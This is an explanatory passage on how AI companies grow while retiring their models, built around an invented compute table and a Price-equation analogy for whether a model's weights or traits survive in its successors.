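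### When a company grows and its models disappear

A company can become more successful every year while all its models go out of use. The figures in this invented example are units of computing power used to serve customers.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 140 | 100 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Whole company | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Whole industry | 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,400 |

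Over the same three years, the company's share rises from 10% to 12.5% and then to 16.7%, while Model 1's share falls from 10% to 3.75% and then to zero. The company's growth may depend on retiring old models, because chips in use for an old model aren't available for its replacement, and extra capacity can be expensive. Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss primarily to computing power bought under short-term commitments, which costs it significantly more than capacity under multi-year deals.

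A company can survive by replacing its models, as an animal does by replacing its cells. But an animal's new skin cells carry the same genes as the old ones, so the genes persist when a cell dies. A new model may share no weights with the one it replaces. If the company trained Model 3 from scratch, Model 1's weights have no descendants, and the two-level Price equation would show a rise for the company and a complete loss within it. If Model 3 is a fine-tune of Model 1, the weights have survived in altered form. If Model 1 wrote some of Model 3's training data, some of its traits may have survived without its weights. If the two models share only a training recipe, only a routine has survived.

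User counts do not show these replacements. According to Rijo, from 9 October 2026 people with free Gemini accounts could use only Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three models previously open to them. Anyone who kept using the app still counted as a Gemini user, even though the other two models had lost their free users.

Customers sometimes resist a model's retirement, as the campaigns to keep GPT-4o showed, and a disappointing replacement can cost a company money, as GPT-6.2 may have done. Companies therefore have reasons to retire models carefully, but those reasons protect a model only while withdrawing it would cost more than running it.

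A model can also outlast the company that made it, because if the company has published the weights, other people can go on running and altering them after it goes bankrupt. And a company can profit from the spread of models that aren't its own. SpaceX develops AI and was probably fifth in computing power among the developers that Epoch AI compared, but it now rents part of its capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. Chips that run Claude or Gemini aren't available for SpaceX's own models, but the company may be better off renting them out.
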